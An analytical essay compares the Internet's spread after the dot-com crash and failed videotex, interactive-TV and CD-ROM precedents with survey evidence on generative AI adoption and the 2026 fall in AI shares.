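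The cables remained usable after their builders failed. At the end of 2003 ST Telemedia, a company from Singapore, bought 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250 million. Owners who had paid so little could charge the low prices that had ruined the builders. Internet companies gained most directly because they could send data over long distances cheaply, in effect at the expense of the builders' shareholders and lenders. Households gained indirectly, through the services those companies could afford to offer. Most households still went online by modem over a telephone line, and a new cable under the Atlantic did not make that connection faster.

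### What people did while prices fell

The table shows the Nasdaq index alongside measures of what people were doing. The adult figures are yearly averages from Pew Research Center, and the household and retail figures come from the Census Bureau.

| | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite, end of year | 2,471 | 1,950 | 1,336 | 2,003 |
| Adults online | 52% | 55% | 59% | 61% |
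| Households with Internet access | 41.5% (August) | 50.4% (September) | no survey | 54.7% (October) |
| Households with a high-speed connection | 4.4% | 9.1% | no survey | 19.9% |
| Online retail sales | about $28 billion | about $34 billion | about $45 billion | about $57 billion |

Every measure of Web use rose each time it was taken. Online retail sales doubled over three years that included a recession, and their share of all retail sales rose from 0.9% to 1.7%.

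The sales figures are more convincing than those from the boom, because dot-coms were then using investors' money to sell at a loss. According to Goldfarb and colleagues, the money promised to venture capital funds for Internet companies fell from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001. If low prices and free delivery had been the main reasons people bought online, sales should have fallen when the money ran out.

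Household internet access kept growing quickly as share prices collapsed, and slowed only after September 2001. The share of households online rose by about 0.7 percentage points a month between August 2000 and September 2001, almost as fast as in the previous 20 months, but by less than 0.2 points a month over the next two years. The crash may have contributed to the slowdown after a delay, through lost jobs and lower incomes. A simpler explanation is that about nine in ten households with a computer were already online by September 2001, so further growth depended on households that would first have to buy one.

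Meanwhile, households that were already connected were paying for faster service. The share of homes with a high-speed connection more than quadrupled, even though it usually cost about twice as much as dial-up. People who were losing interest in the Internet would have been unlikely to pay that much more for it.

### Three questions in one price

A share price combines judgments about whether people will use the technology, whether anyone will profit from it, and whether shares bought at today's price will earn a good return.

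Suppose investors expect a website to attract 10 million users and make a yearly profit of $10 from each. They value it at 20 times its yearly profit, or $2 billion. All 10 million users arrive, but competition reduces the profit to $2 per user, so the company is worth only $400 million. The investors have lost 80% of their money even though they predicted adoption correctly. If the profit had stayed at $10 per user, anyone who bought when excitement had raised the company's valuation to $6 billion would still have lost two-thirds of their money.

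For browsers, the first two answers differed. Nearly everyone who used the Web needed a browser, but selling them profitably became very hard once Microsoft gave its own away. With fiber, the second and third answers differed, because the cables were useful to businesses and eventually carried a great deal of traffic, but the people who had paid to lay them lost a lot of money.

The questions also need different evidence. Surveys and records of what people do online can answer the first. Answering the second requires knowing how much each customer costs to serve and how easily a rival could offer the same thing. Only the third depends on the share price, and someone who wants to know whether ordinary people will take up a technology doesn't need to answer it.

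Amazon's customers kept coming back after the crash, and the company had its first profitable year in 2003. In April 2004, when Pastor and Veronesi were writing, its shares cost about the same as they had four years earlier. An investor who bought in April 2000, expecting Amazon to keep its customers and become profitable, would have been right about both but made almost no money on the shares.

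## Comparing the Web with technologies that did not spread

The Web is a single case, and people study it because it succeeded. It was slow in 1995, and clever people mocked it, but the same was true of plenty of technologies that failed, so a slow and mocked product today will not necessarily catch on. A feature predicts success only if it is more common among technologies that spread than among those that did not, which means an observer needs to look at both.

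Technologies that failed to spread are harder to find than those that succeeded. David Gerard, who writes about technology, points out that people remember the successes more easily because they are surrounded by them, which he calls survivor bias. He also describes hindsight bias, in which people unconsciously remember their own or others' predictions as more accurate than they were.

### Prestel, Viewtron and Gateway

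The technologies most similar to the Web were the videotex services of the 1980s, which sent pages of text and simple graphics over a telephone line to a television set. Customers could read news, shop, bank and, on some services, send messages.

Britain's Post Office, which then ran the telephone network, launched Prestel in September 1979. Its planners expected the number of users to snowball, and Prestel's director hoped for a million sets by 1984, according to *The Viability of Viewdata as a Mass Medium* (Davenport, 2023). By 1984 customers had bought about 24,000 sets, 20,000 of them for businesses. *How Britain Almost Got Its Own Internet* (Lean, 2016) gives a higher figure of about 60,000 subscribers in 1985, probably because people could by then connect a home computer instead of buying a Prestel set. The service peaked at 90,000 subscribers, fewer than one for every 200 British households.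 About 30,000 were left when a new company took it over in April 1994, according to *Prestel rings the changes as BT hangs up* (Bibby, 1994).

Prestel was expensive. In 1981 an adapter for an existing television cost £200, and a large color set with Prestel built in cost £1,500. Users also paid for a subscription, the telephone call, daytime computer use and some pages, which cost up to 50 pence each.

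The Post Office launched Prestel before it had the results of a study it had paid for, which could have warned it that many households would not want the service. According to Davenport, 1,550 volunteers in homes and businesses agreed to take a free set for six months. After two months, 25% of the households thought they might keep Prestel once they had to pay, and almost 50% said they would not. Among businesses, 52% planned to keep it and 13% did not. Because these people had volunteered, the general public was probably even less interested.

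In the United States, the newspaper company Knight-Ridder opened Viewtron in October 1983 and closed it in March 1986, after losing $50 million on it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Old Demons at Bay*. The number of subscribers had grown from about 3,000 to more than 20,000 in the last six months, the newspaper reported in *Knight-Ridder is closing its videotext service* (1986). If growth had continued at that rate, Viewtron would have had nearly 900,000 subscribers a year later. Rapid growth from such a small base is weak evidence of how far a service will spread. The closure doesn't prove that nobody wanted Viewtron either, since the company said it closed the service because it wasn't profitable.

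Times Mirror, the newspaper company that later paid for the Times Mirror Center's surveys, had a similar service in California called Gateway. Its former managing editor described in AJR's *The Videotex Debacle* (1994) what went wrong. The company first gave 300 households the service free. The test showed some demand but could not show how much people would pay or how much frustration they would put up with. The researchers on Prestel had learned more by asking what people would do when the free period ended.

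After Gateway began charging in 1984, about 60% of its subscribers left each month. At that rate, only 6 of every 100 new customers would have remained after three months, though newcomers probably left fastest and some customers stayed much longer. Turnover was still far higher than among the Internet users Pew called again in 1996, only about one in six of whom had quit. Customers complained that Gateway's bills could exceed $50 a month, that advertisers' logos took too long to appear, and that the service tied up the telephone. Gateway closed in 1986 with about 2,000 subscribers.

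According to AJR, the industry lost $100 million or more on videotex. Poynter (2003), a journalism institute, reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen & Hamilton had predicted that electronic retailing would be worth $50 billion to $60 billion by the mid-1990s. Online retail sales reached that range in 2003.

In November 1994, Gateway's former editor worried that publishers rushing to put newspapers online would repeat the mistake. Anyone who judged online services by their predecessors then would have been pessimistic, just before the Web began to spread quickly. But the editor also noticed that many more families had computers and fast modems, and called this a new kind of market rather than just a bigger one.

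### Interactive television in Orlando

*Deconstructing Interactive TV Networks* (Kim, 1999) reports that in the early 1990s, telephone and cable companies considered interactive television a more practical way to build the "information superhighway" than the Internet, which looked anarchic.

Time Warner opened the most ambitious trial, the Full Service Network, in the suburbs of Orlando, Florida, on December 14, 1994. Customers could order films and pizza, play games against neighbors, and shop from catalogs. Each home needed a box that cost about $4,500, according to Next TV's *Orlando Revisited*. Kim reports that the network had only 62 home subscribers in June 1995, when about 25 million Americans were already going online. It did not reach the planned 4,000 until the middle of 1996.

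Time Warner announced the end of the trial in 1997 and never published its cost. Anonymous sources told the press that it was between $300 million and $500 million, which works out at $75,000 to $125,000 per home. Most of that probably went on developing the technology.

While the network was still a plan, Mark Stahlman, a New York analyst, argued that it would be too expensive for a long time and that people liked leaving the house to shop and rent videos. The Moscow Times' *Infobahn still a distant prospect* quotes his estimate of $15,000 per subscriber. He was right about the cost but less right about demand, because video on demand, the trial's main attraction, spread once the equipment became cheaper. Ten years after the launch, Time Warner's cable company had more than 1.4 million video-on-demand subscribers, according to Next TV's *FSN's Digital Legacy, 10 Years Later*.

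The trial failed as a product, but it was poor evidence about whether people wanted films on demand. Next TV's account suggests that the Internet also did better partly because companies that made interactive material preferred to put it on an open network that anyone could reach rather than on one cable company's closed system.

### Minitel's free terminals

France's videotex service, Minitel, used much the same technology as Prestel and reached far more people. Between 1983 and 1991 the state telephone company gave away 5 million terminals, according to the OECD's *France's Experience with the Minitel* (1998). The planners understood that people would not want a terminal without services and that companies would not create services without users, so they paid to start both. They put the telephone directory online, charged for other companies' services through the telephone bill, and passed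 on the companies' share. By 1993 there were 6.5 million terminals, 23,000 services and 14.5 million users. In 1994 about 1.2 million French households bought something through Minitel, while 800,000 American households did so over the Internet.

Comparing Minitel with Prestel suggests that the price of the equipment mattered a great deal. But the two systems differed in more than price. The French government came to require Minitel for some tasks, such as registering at a university, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel*.

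People with free Minitel terminals used them little. The OECD's figures for 1993 come to about 113 million hours of use, including the directory, or 17 hours a year for each terminal. That is about 3 minutes a day, while members of America Online averaged 14 minutes a day in 1996, even before the flat fee. Most Minitel services charged by the minute, which would have discouraged long sessions and also gave companies little reason to make their services quick to use.

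Some accounts exaggerate how far Minitel spread. Trecolle and Murutampunzi (2012), in *France pulls plug on Internet forerunner Minitel*, say that it was in nine million homes at its height. The OECD found terminals in about five million homes, or 22%, in the mid-1990s. The larger number probably comes from an estimate, quoted in History of Information's *The Minitel*, of almost nine million terminals in 1999, including personal computers that could connect to the network.

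By the mid-1990s Minitel looked old. It had slow black-and-white pages, no links to click and no general e-mail system, and outside companies could do little to improve technology that the telephone company controlled. *Lessons learned from Minitel for the Internet* (1998) puts the number of French Internet users at only about 1.1 million in May 1997. *Technological national learning in France* argues that the country's early lead with Minitel held the Internet back, although few French homes had a computer. The Web eventually replaced Minitel, which closed on June 30, 2012, with about 400,000 terminals still in use.

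Whether Minitel counts as a success depends on the test. It lasted almost 30 years and a quarter of the population used it, but it failed if the test is reaching half of all households.

### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases that an observer compares with a new one. The base rate is the share of those cases that had a given outcome, such as reaching half of households. An observer in 1995 could have put the Internet into several reference classes, and the choice would have changed the base rate.

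None of the four videotex services described here reached half of households. Four cases are too few to show that the true success rate is zero. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives an estimate of one in six, or 17%. This estimate depends on counting Viewtron and Gateway as separate cases, although they were similar services in the same country and closed in the same year.

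Communication networks look much more promising if the class includes only the ones people remember. Most American homes had acquired a telephone, a radio and a television, and by 1995 most had cable. But the class should also include picture telephones, which AT&T tried to sell in the 1970s with little success. People did take up video calls decades later, on computers and phones they already owned, so the base rate also depends on how long one waits before counting a technology as a failure.

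Among consumer electronics, the videocassette recorder spread but quadraphonic stereo, which needed four speakers, did not. Heavily promoted products seem to fare worse. The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts* reviews a book in which Steven Schnaars examined dozens of old forecasts, and it lists quadraphonic stereo, picture telephones and interactive television among the failed products that were expected to spread across the country. But like the lists of failed Internet predictions, this list leaves out successes, such as color television, so it does not give a base rate.

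### Studies of many technologies

In 2024 The Economist tried to estimate such rates from the records of Gartner, a research firm that has published lists of fashionable technologies for decades. Gartner places each one on a "hype cycle," which runs from innovation through excitement and disappointment to widespread use. The Economist found that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went through all these stages. It also estimated that six in ten of those that reached the disappointment stage never recovered.

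The first figure leaves out technologies that came into wide use without a period of disappointment, and The Economist says there were many of these, so it is not an overall success rate. If the two estimates describe the same set of technologies, the fifth that recovered were four-tenths of all those that went through a period of disappointment. That means about half of the whole set went through one (0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5), and about 30% never recovered. The other half either spread smoothly or faded in some other way, so the overall success rate could be anywhere between 20% and 70%.

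Gartner's lists are also an odd sample. They include business software that households don't buy, and they omit some successes. The investor Michael Mullany, whose work The Economist extended, studied 20 years of the lists. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, a summary from his firm, Icon Ventures, says that the predictions had held up "not that well." According to *Worth Reading* (2020), Mullany found that many technologies died, while some major ones went unnoticed even as they became mainstream.

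Marketing researchers have better data on household products. In *Will It Ever Fly?* (1997), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis showed that sales of successful new products typically stay low for some years and then suddenly take off, with an average increase of more than 400%. *Take-off Disruption*, a textbook summary of that research, reports an average wait of six years before takeoff, when only 1.7% of households owned the product. In a later study of 30 kinds of product, Golder and Tellis (2004) found that sales grew by about 45% a year for eight years after takeoff, which would multiply them almost 20-fold.

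These figures describe how fast successful products spread, but not how many products succeed. Tellis, Golder and Foster (2012), in *Predicting Sales Takeoff for Whirlpool's New Personal Valet*, point out that most earlier models used sales from around the time of takeoff and assumed that takeoff would happen. Such studies would seldom include a product that never took off.

The takeoff figure of 1.7% of households is still a useful check. Prestel never came close to it, whereas 14% of American adults were online by June 1995. The number of Americans subscribing to an online service had risen from 5 million in the winter of 1994 to nearly 12 million. An observer then had good reason to compare the Internet with the narrower class of products that had already found millions of users, such as Minitel and the CD-ROM drive, rather than with products that never took off.

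### Combining a base rate with a sign

A base rate is a starting point, which an observer should adjust for what is known about the particular technology.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 5 technologies of a certain kind succeed, meaning that they reach half of households, and that some sign, such as low turnover among early customers, appears in 60% of the successes and 20% of the failures. Out of 100 technologies, 20 succeed and 12 of these show the sign, while 80 fail and 16 of these show it. Of the 28 technologies that show the sign, 12 succeed, so seeing it raises the estimated chance of success from 20% to about 43%.

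The same calculation is quicker with odds, the number of successes for each failure:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × (how common the sign is among successes / how common it is among failures)

Here the odds of success rise from 1:4 to 3:4, which is again a 43% probability. Even with a fairly strong sign, failure is more likely, because failures were four times as common to begin with.

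The result depends heavily on the reference class. The table keeps the same sign and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Chance of success after seeing the sign |
|---|---|
| 5% | 14% |
| 20% | 43% |
| 50% | 75% |

A second sign of the same strength would raise the probability from 43% to 69%, but only if it were independent of the first. Low turnover and frequent use, for instance, are not independent, because people who use a service every day seldom cancel it. Multiplying the odds by three for each would count much of the evidence twice.

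### The CD-ROM drive in June 1995

In June 1995, CD-ROM drives, which read compact discs holding software such as games and encyclopedias, looked more promising than going online. The Times Mirror Center found that 48% of home computer users had a CD-ROM drive. Of the people who used one, 40% said they would miss it "a lot," compared with 32% of people who went online. CD-ROM users made up 15% of adults and online users 14%. Each group included roughly 500 or more respondents, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap in their answers.

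Other results also favored CD-ROMs. Fifty-two percent of CD-ROM users used their drive at least once a week. People who had bought a computer in the previous two years were more likely than earlier buyers to have a CD-ROM drive and less likely to use an online service, which suggested that the mass market was moving toward CD-ROMs.

The CD-ROM drive succeeded in the short run, by the test of reaching half of households. Drives became standard equipment, and by 2001 more than half of American households had a computer, nearly always with a disc drive. But the disc did not last as a way of getting information at home. Microsoft, which had sold its Encarta encyclopedia on CD-ROM, discontinued it in 2009.

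The survey question measured how much people valued each technology as it was in 1995. A CD-ROM encyclopedia would contain the same articles a year later, so a family that wanted something new had to buy another disc. A family with an Internet connection could read whatever other people had added since, and the number of websites had grown more than eightfold in the previous year. The 1995 average for going online also included many beginners, and a fair comparison would have separated new and experienced users of both technologies.

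An observer in June 1995 could have noticed that online services had more room to improve than reference discs. It would have been much harder to know how quickly they would improve, or that the Web would make most reference discs unnecessary. A forecaster would have done better to give both technologies a good chance than to try to pick a winner.

### Signs chosen in advance or in hindsight

In hindsight, three signs seem to favor the Internet: people could use it to reach others they knew, outsiders kept adding material at no extra cost to the user, and access was getting cheaper. The table shows how the other cases compare on each.

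| | Could reach many people the user knew | Outsiders could publish cheaply | Cost to users was falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestel, 1981 | No | No, about £5,000 a year plus £5 a page | Slowly |
| Minitel, early 1990s | Partly, through chat services | Partly, from about 100,000 francs | Terminals were free, but use was not |
| Orlando trial, 1995 | No | No | No |
| CD-ROM, 1995 | No | No, publishers had to make and sell discs | Yes |
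| Internet, 1995 | Yes, for some groups | Yes | Yes |

The Internet scores highest on the three signs, but this is weak evidence that they predict adoption. With only five cases and dozens of possible signs, anyone who already knows the outcomes can find three that fit. The signs also fail to explain the CD-ROM drive, which reached most homes despite showing only one of them. They may be better at predicting whether a technology will become more useful after people buy it than whether people will buy it.

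What people wrote at the time offers some protection against hindsight. In May 1995, Bill Gates described how users and publishers were attracting one another to the Internet. In 1989, Schnaars advised asking, among other things, whether a new technology offered customers real benefits over what they already had. By that standard Prestel was in trouble from the start, since most of the households in its trial called it expensive and a luxury. But a network effect that exists only in a plan is no evidence that a technology will be adopted. Prestel's managers had counted on one as confidently as Gates did, but by 1995 millions of people were already online.

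Applying the signs to a later technology is a stricter test. Television makers began promoting 3D sets heavily in 2010, and prices soon fell. But viewers had to wear special glasses, few companies could afford to make 3D programs, and a set did not become more useful when a friend bought one. The sports network ESPN started a 3D channel in 2010 and closed it in 2013, and the last big manufacturers, LG and Sony, dropped the feature in 2017. Of the three signs, 3D television had only the falling price. Many buyers had 3D only because it came with the better sets, much as millions of families in 1995 owned a modem that nobody used.

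## Applying the precedent to generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a person's instructions. It reached a mass market in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and carries out written requests. By May 2026, 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI.

### How many Americans use it

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have asked about generative AI in a national online survey since 2024. About 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 answer each round, according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). The survey company Qualtrics draws them from a panel of some 15 million people, whom it recruited online and pays to take part. It invites a mix of people that resembles the population in age, sex, education and income, and the researchers weight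 the answers to correct the remaining differences.

People who answer online surveys for money may be more comfortable with technology than their neighbors, and weighting by age or income can't correct for that. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares its online survey results with those of a Pew Research Center survey that chose homes at random from postal addresses and included people without Internet access. In February 2024, Pew found that 27% of people aged 18 to 64 had ever used ChatGPT. The online surveys that August and November gave 29%. If some of that difference came from people taking up ChatGPT in the six to nine months between the surveys, the online panel does not seem to have exaggerated its use by much.

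*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* put the share using generative AI in late 2024 at 39.6% in its earlier version and 45% in its published version. By May 2026, the share had grown by at least 17 percentage points from either figure.

These figures leave out people aged 65 and over, who make up a little under a quarter of American adults. Even if none of them used generative AI, about 48% of all adults would have been using it in May 2026. If they were half as likely to use it as younger adults, the share would be about 55%.

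Companies' own totals are larger but harder to interpret. OpenAI reported more than 300 million weekly users worldwide in December 2024 and 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. Alphabet said in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Adding the two totals would count many people twice, and a monthly total includes people who don't use the app every week.

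### Which launch date to use

Bick, Blandin and Deming compared the adoption of generative AI with that of the personal computer and the Internet, counting years from each technology's first mass-market product. The starting dates were August 1981 for the computer, when the IBM PC was released, and April 1995 for the Internet, when the government's backbone closed. They chose these dates partly by asking ChatGPT. On this count, adoption after two years had reached 39.6% for generative AI and about 20% for the Internet. The computer reached about 20% after three years.

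Other start dates are just as defensible. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that three popular home computers went on sale in 1977, which would make the computer seven years old in 1984 instead of three. April 1995 is a late start date for the Internet, since 14% of American adults were already online that June. The table uses Pew's surveys of adults to compare generative AI in May 2026 with the Internet at the same age.

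| Starting date | Three and a half years later | Share using it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | May 2026 | 62% of people aged 18–64, or at least 48% of all adults |
| Closure of the backbone, April 1995 | Late 1998 | 41% of adults |
| First official release of Mosaic, April 1993 | Fall 1996 | About 22% of adults |

Generative AI is ahead of the Internet on both dates, but it also existed before its mass-market product. OpenAI first let outside developers use GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, in June 2020. Counting from then, generative AI was almost six years old in May 2026. Six years after the backbone closed, 55% of adults were online. The estimate for generative AI is about the same if older adults are half as likely to use it.

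Comparing the two technologies from a similar level of use avoids relying on their launch dates. Use of generative AI rose from 45% to 62% of people aged 18 to 64 in about a year and a half. Internet use took about three years to rise from 47% of adults in mid-2000 to 61% in 2003. The age groups differ, but generative AI seems to have spread about twice as fast at this stage.

Generative AI's growth looks less unusual when compared with the Internet's earlier years. If everyone will eventually use generative AI, the logistic formula gives it a growth rate of about 0.46 a year between November 2024 and May 2026. The Internet's rate was 0.42 between June 1995 and November 1998, and it slowed later. Extending the AI curve by two years gives 80% adoption in May 2028, but a curve through the same two data points with a ceiling of 70% gives only 69%. The curve therefore cannot show where growth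 will stop, as was also true for the Internet in 1998.

### Using it and using it often

In the 2024 surveys, 39.6% of people used generative AI, but only 9.2% had used it every day in the previous week. Another 23.1% had used it on some days, and 7.3% not at all that week. The adoption rate could therefore be reported as 40% or 9%, depending on whether it counts all users or only daily users. The 40% figure is not directly comparable to the 18% of adults who had used the Internet at home in the past month in 1998, because the two surveys asked about different things.

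Use at work follows a similar pattern. In late 2024, according to the published paper, 27% of employed people had used generative AI for their jobs in the previous week, 10% on every workday and 17% on some. By May 2026, 45% of workers used it for their jobs, though this figure includes people who had not used it in the previous week.

Among people who used generative AI for work, the average time spent with it each week stayed flat between November 2024 and May 2026, according to Bick and colleagues. People may still have found it more useful with experience, because newcomers can hide such a change, as they did in Pew's surveys of how much people would miss the Internet. Suppose that 27 of every 100 workers use AI for five hours a week, and another 18 then start using it for three hours a week. If the average among users is still five hours, the original 27 must now average more than six.

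The surveys offer little direct evidence about retention. A rising share of users shows only that more people start using AI than stop. A follow-up like Pew's 1996 callbacks would show whether people who try AI for homework or a cover letter still use it a year later.

### Time saved and tasks

In 2024 the researchers asked people who used generative AI at work how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Users reported an average saving of 5.4% of their working time, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the average saving was 1.4%.

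Users' estimates of how much time a tool saves them each week are more informative than a general rating of usefulness, but they still depend on guessing how long the work would have taken without it. People who like a tool may overestimate the time it saves. They may also leave out the time they spend checking its mistakes, or spend the time saved on something other than work.

Since August 2025 the researchers have also shown workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they do, and which of those generative AI regularly helps with. Among people who read documents to gather technical information, 61% used AI for it. The figure was about the same for preparing research reports, and no task exceeded 70%.

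Nobody who drove trucks or collected samples from patients reported using AI for those tasks. Some of these zeros may be based on as few as 20 answers, which would be consistent with a true rate as high as 14%. Still, the pattern is plausible, because chatbots can help with tasks like summarizing a report but can't do physical work.

Bick and colleagues call this adoption "widespread but shallow." In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used generative AI, but more than 70% used it in only about one in six. The share was 81% among computer programmers and 8% among receptionists. Even people doing the same task often differed in whether they used it, so the technology's abilities only partly explain who uses it.

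Experts had tried to predict which jobs AI would affect by rating how well it could perform each job's tasks. These ratings explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in AI use across occupations, depending on whose ratings were used. Clerical workers used AI less than the ratings implied, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. The experts could not easily judge whether a particular clerk's employer would allow the clerk to use AI.

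Records of chatbot conversations show what users do, but not who doesn't use chatbots, and rarely what job a user has. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing documents, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list editing as a task. A lawyer polishing a contract and a scientist revising a paper would both look like editors in these records.

Experienced users applied AI to more tasks than newer users did. They may have learned new uses over time, or the most enthusiastic people may have started first. Bick and colleagues also found that factors that led people to use AI at work predicted use outside work, even though those factors probably had little to do with enthusiasm. This suggests that people learn from using AI at work, much as people who first went online for work in the 1990s later went online for pleasure too. If so, people will probably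 use AI for more tasks as they gain experience.

### What is easier than in 1995

Unlike a family going online in 1995, someone who wants to try a chatbot usually already has what they need. In 2022, 96.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a home with Internet access, and many AI products have free versions. Outside work, 34% of people used generative AI in 2024, while only 5% had used a computer at home in 1984. Lower costs probably explain much of this difference. At work, where employers usually bought the computers, the shares were close, at 27% for generative AI and 25% for computers.

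A high number of users is therefore weaker evidence of value for AI. A family that spent $1,200 on a computer must have expected a lot from it, whereas someone may try a free chatbot out of curiosity. Regular use and willingness to pay are more informative for AI than they were for a product that people had to buy first.

Free use may also not last, because each answer uses computing power that somebody has to pay for. AI companies could raise prices, as America Online did, or they could limit free use or add advertising. If many people use AI only because it is free, the number of users could then fall, which seldom happened with the Internet.

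Network effects are also weaker for generative AI, since a chatbot can explain a tax form to someone even if nobody else in town uses a chatbot. Generative AI therefore depends less on a critical mass of users and can spread quickly from the start. But users can also leave more easily, because giving up a chatbot, unlike giving up e-mail, doesn't cut them off from other people. People may still learn about AI from colleagues, as computer buyers learned from their neighbors.

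Some people use generative AI without having chosen it. In 2024, 14% of people reported using it inside existing software, such as Microsoft Copilot. An employer may require a program that includes it, and a search engine may put an AI answer above its links. Having such a tool is weak evidence that a person wants it, as was true of the browser that came with Windows.

Bick and colleagues treat their survey figures as a lower limit, because people may not notice AI that suggests the end of a sentence. But the figures also include workers who use AI only because a manager told them to, so it is hard to say whether they are too low or too high as a measure of voluntary use. Asking people whether they would keep using AI if it were switched off by default would help to show whether they use it by choice or only because it is convenient.

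### Firms and the case for slow change

Surveys of firms have found much less AI use than surveys of workers. The Census Bureau found that 5.4% of firms used AI in February 2024, and soon afterward more than a quarter of workers reported using generative AI in their jobs. The share of firms reached about 9% by mid-2025. It rose to about 17% after the bureau began asking, late that year, about AI in any business function instead of only in producing goods or services, and much of that increase came from the change in wording.

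The gap between adoption by firms and by workers has at least two causes. A large company counts as one firm however many people work there, so the smallest firms dominate the total. Employees also use AI that their employers haven't adopted. Bick and colleagues quote Aaron Levie, the head of the storage company Box, who saw the same thing in the early 2010s, when frustrated office workers signed up for Box on their own and brought it into their companies. These workers must have found the product useful, but an employee who drafts letters with a chatbot has not changed how the firm operates.

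Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that deep changes from AI will take decades. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products and from the spread of those products through the economy. Even if invention is fast, the spread depends on how quickly people, organizations and laws can change. Factory owners took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganize their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes can kill, as in medicine.

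They also objected to comparisons based on the number of users, noting that although 40% of adults used generative AI in August 2024, it assisted with no more than about 3.5% of work hours. The estimated share of hours rose to between 1% and 5% in the revised working paper, and to between 1% and 7% in the published version.

The 2026 survey supports much of their argument. Use varied even among people doing the same task, and people who used AI at work were not, on average, spending more hours using it than before. Small businesses in 2001 had likewise adopted the Internet widely, but few used it extensively. Connecting AI to a wholesaler's stock records takes the same kind of work as connecting a website to them did.

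Some evidence points the other way. The share of workers using generative AI rose from about 27% to 45% in less than two years, and in some technical occupations it is above 80%. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) reports that a filing published in October 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, showed soaring revenue. Businesses that pay large sums for AI are probably doing more with it than drafting letters. A few heavy users can also matter a great deal, as manufacturers did in 2000 with their electronic orders.

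The main uncertainty is whether AI can do some of the adapting itself. In the 1990s people had to write the software that connected a website to a stockroom. If AI can write and test such software, that obstacle shrinks, but firms would still need to retrain staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and persuade customers such as hospitals to trust the results. The share of firms that have dropped an old procedure because AI replaced it would be better evidence of adaptation than the total number of users.

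### The fall in AI shares

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, reached a record on October 6, 2026, and was 11.6% lower by November 20. AI-related shares fell much further. James Mackintosh, a Wall Street Journal columnist, compared them with the dot-com crash. The table uses figures from Mackintosh (2026), in *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?*

| Fall from the year's high | To the end of 2000 | To about November 20, 2026 |
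|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |

The average fall was 52% in 2000 and 51% in 2026. But Mackintosh chose big companies that still exist, so the list leaves out the dot-coms that closed. The comparison also covers only the early part of the dot-com crash. By October 2002, the Nasdaq had lost more than half of its end-of-2000 value.

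The Busan Ilbo's *AI주 급락, 2000년 닷컴버블 붕괴와 닮았다* (2026), a South Korean report on Mackintosh's column, describes him as sure only that a smaller bubble in data-center shares has burst. He thinks it plausible but unproven that a larger AI bubble is deflating. Semiconductor shares had doubled before falling 43%, which would still leave them 14% above their price before the rise.

Some shares fell partly because of the growth of AI, so their fall was not a sign that the public was losing interest in it. Intel's shares lost 29% in one day in October after it forecast slow sales of personal computers. Lang and Uberti attribute part of that weakness to the AI boom, which had driven up the price of memory chips. Alphabet's shares lost 13% the day before, after growth in Google's search advertising slowed, partly because people were using its AI mode.

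Prices then partly recovered. By December 1, the S&P 500 was 5.3% below its record, according to AP's *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover more* (2026), but Nvidia was still down about 34%.

Anthropic went public on November 19, offering 980 million shares at $83 each, according to ABC News's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. They fell below $83 on the fourth trading day but reached $112.71 on December 2, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026). Use of Anthropic's products is very unlikely to have changed that much in two weeks.

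Only about 5% of Anthropic's shares were on offer, an even smaller fraction than dot-coms typically sold. Such scarcity could let a few optimists strongly influence the price, as in Ofek and Richardson's account of the 1990s. But that 5% was worth more than $80 billion, so selling it required far more buyers than any dot-com needed.

### Whether it is 2000 again

People who expect a repeat of the 2000 crash point mainly to how companies pay for AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is more likely to spread to others. The largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

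Financing is circular when a supplier funds its customer's purchases. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker records $10 billion in sales, although nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. If the public later spends too little on AI, the chipmaker loses its investment and a customer. The builders of fiber networks had also spent heavily to meet demand that did not yet exist.

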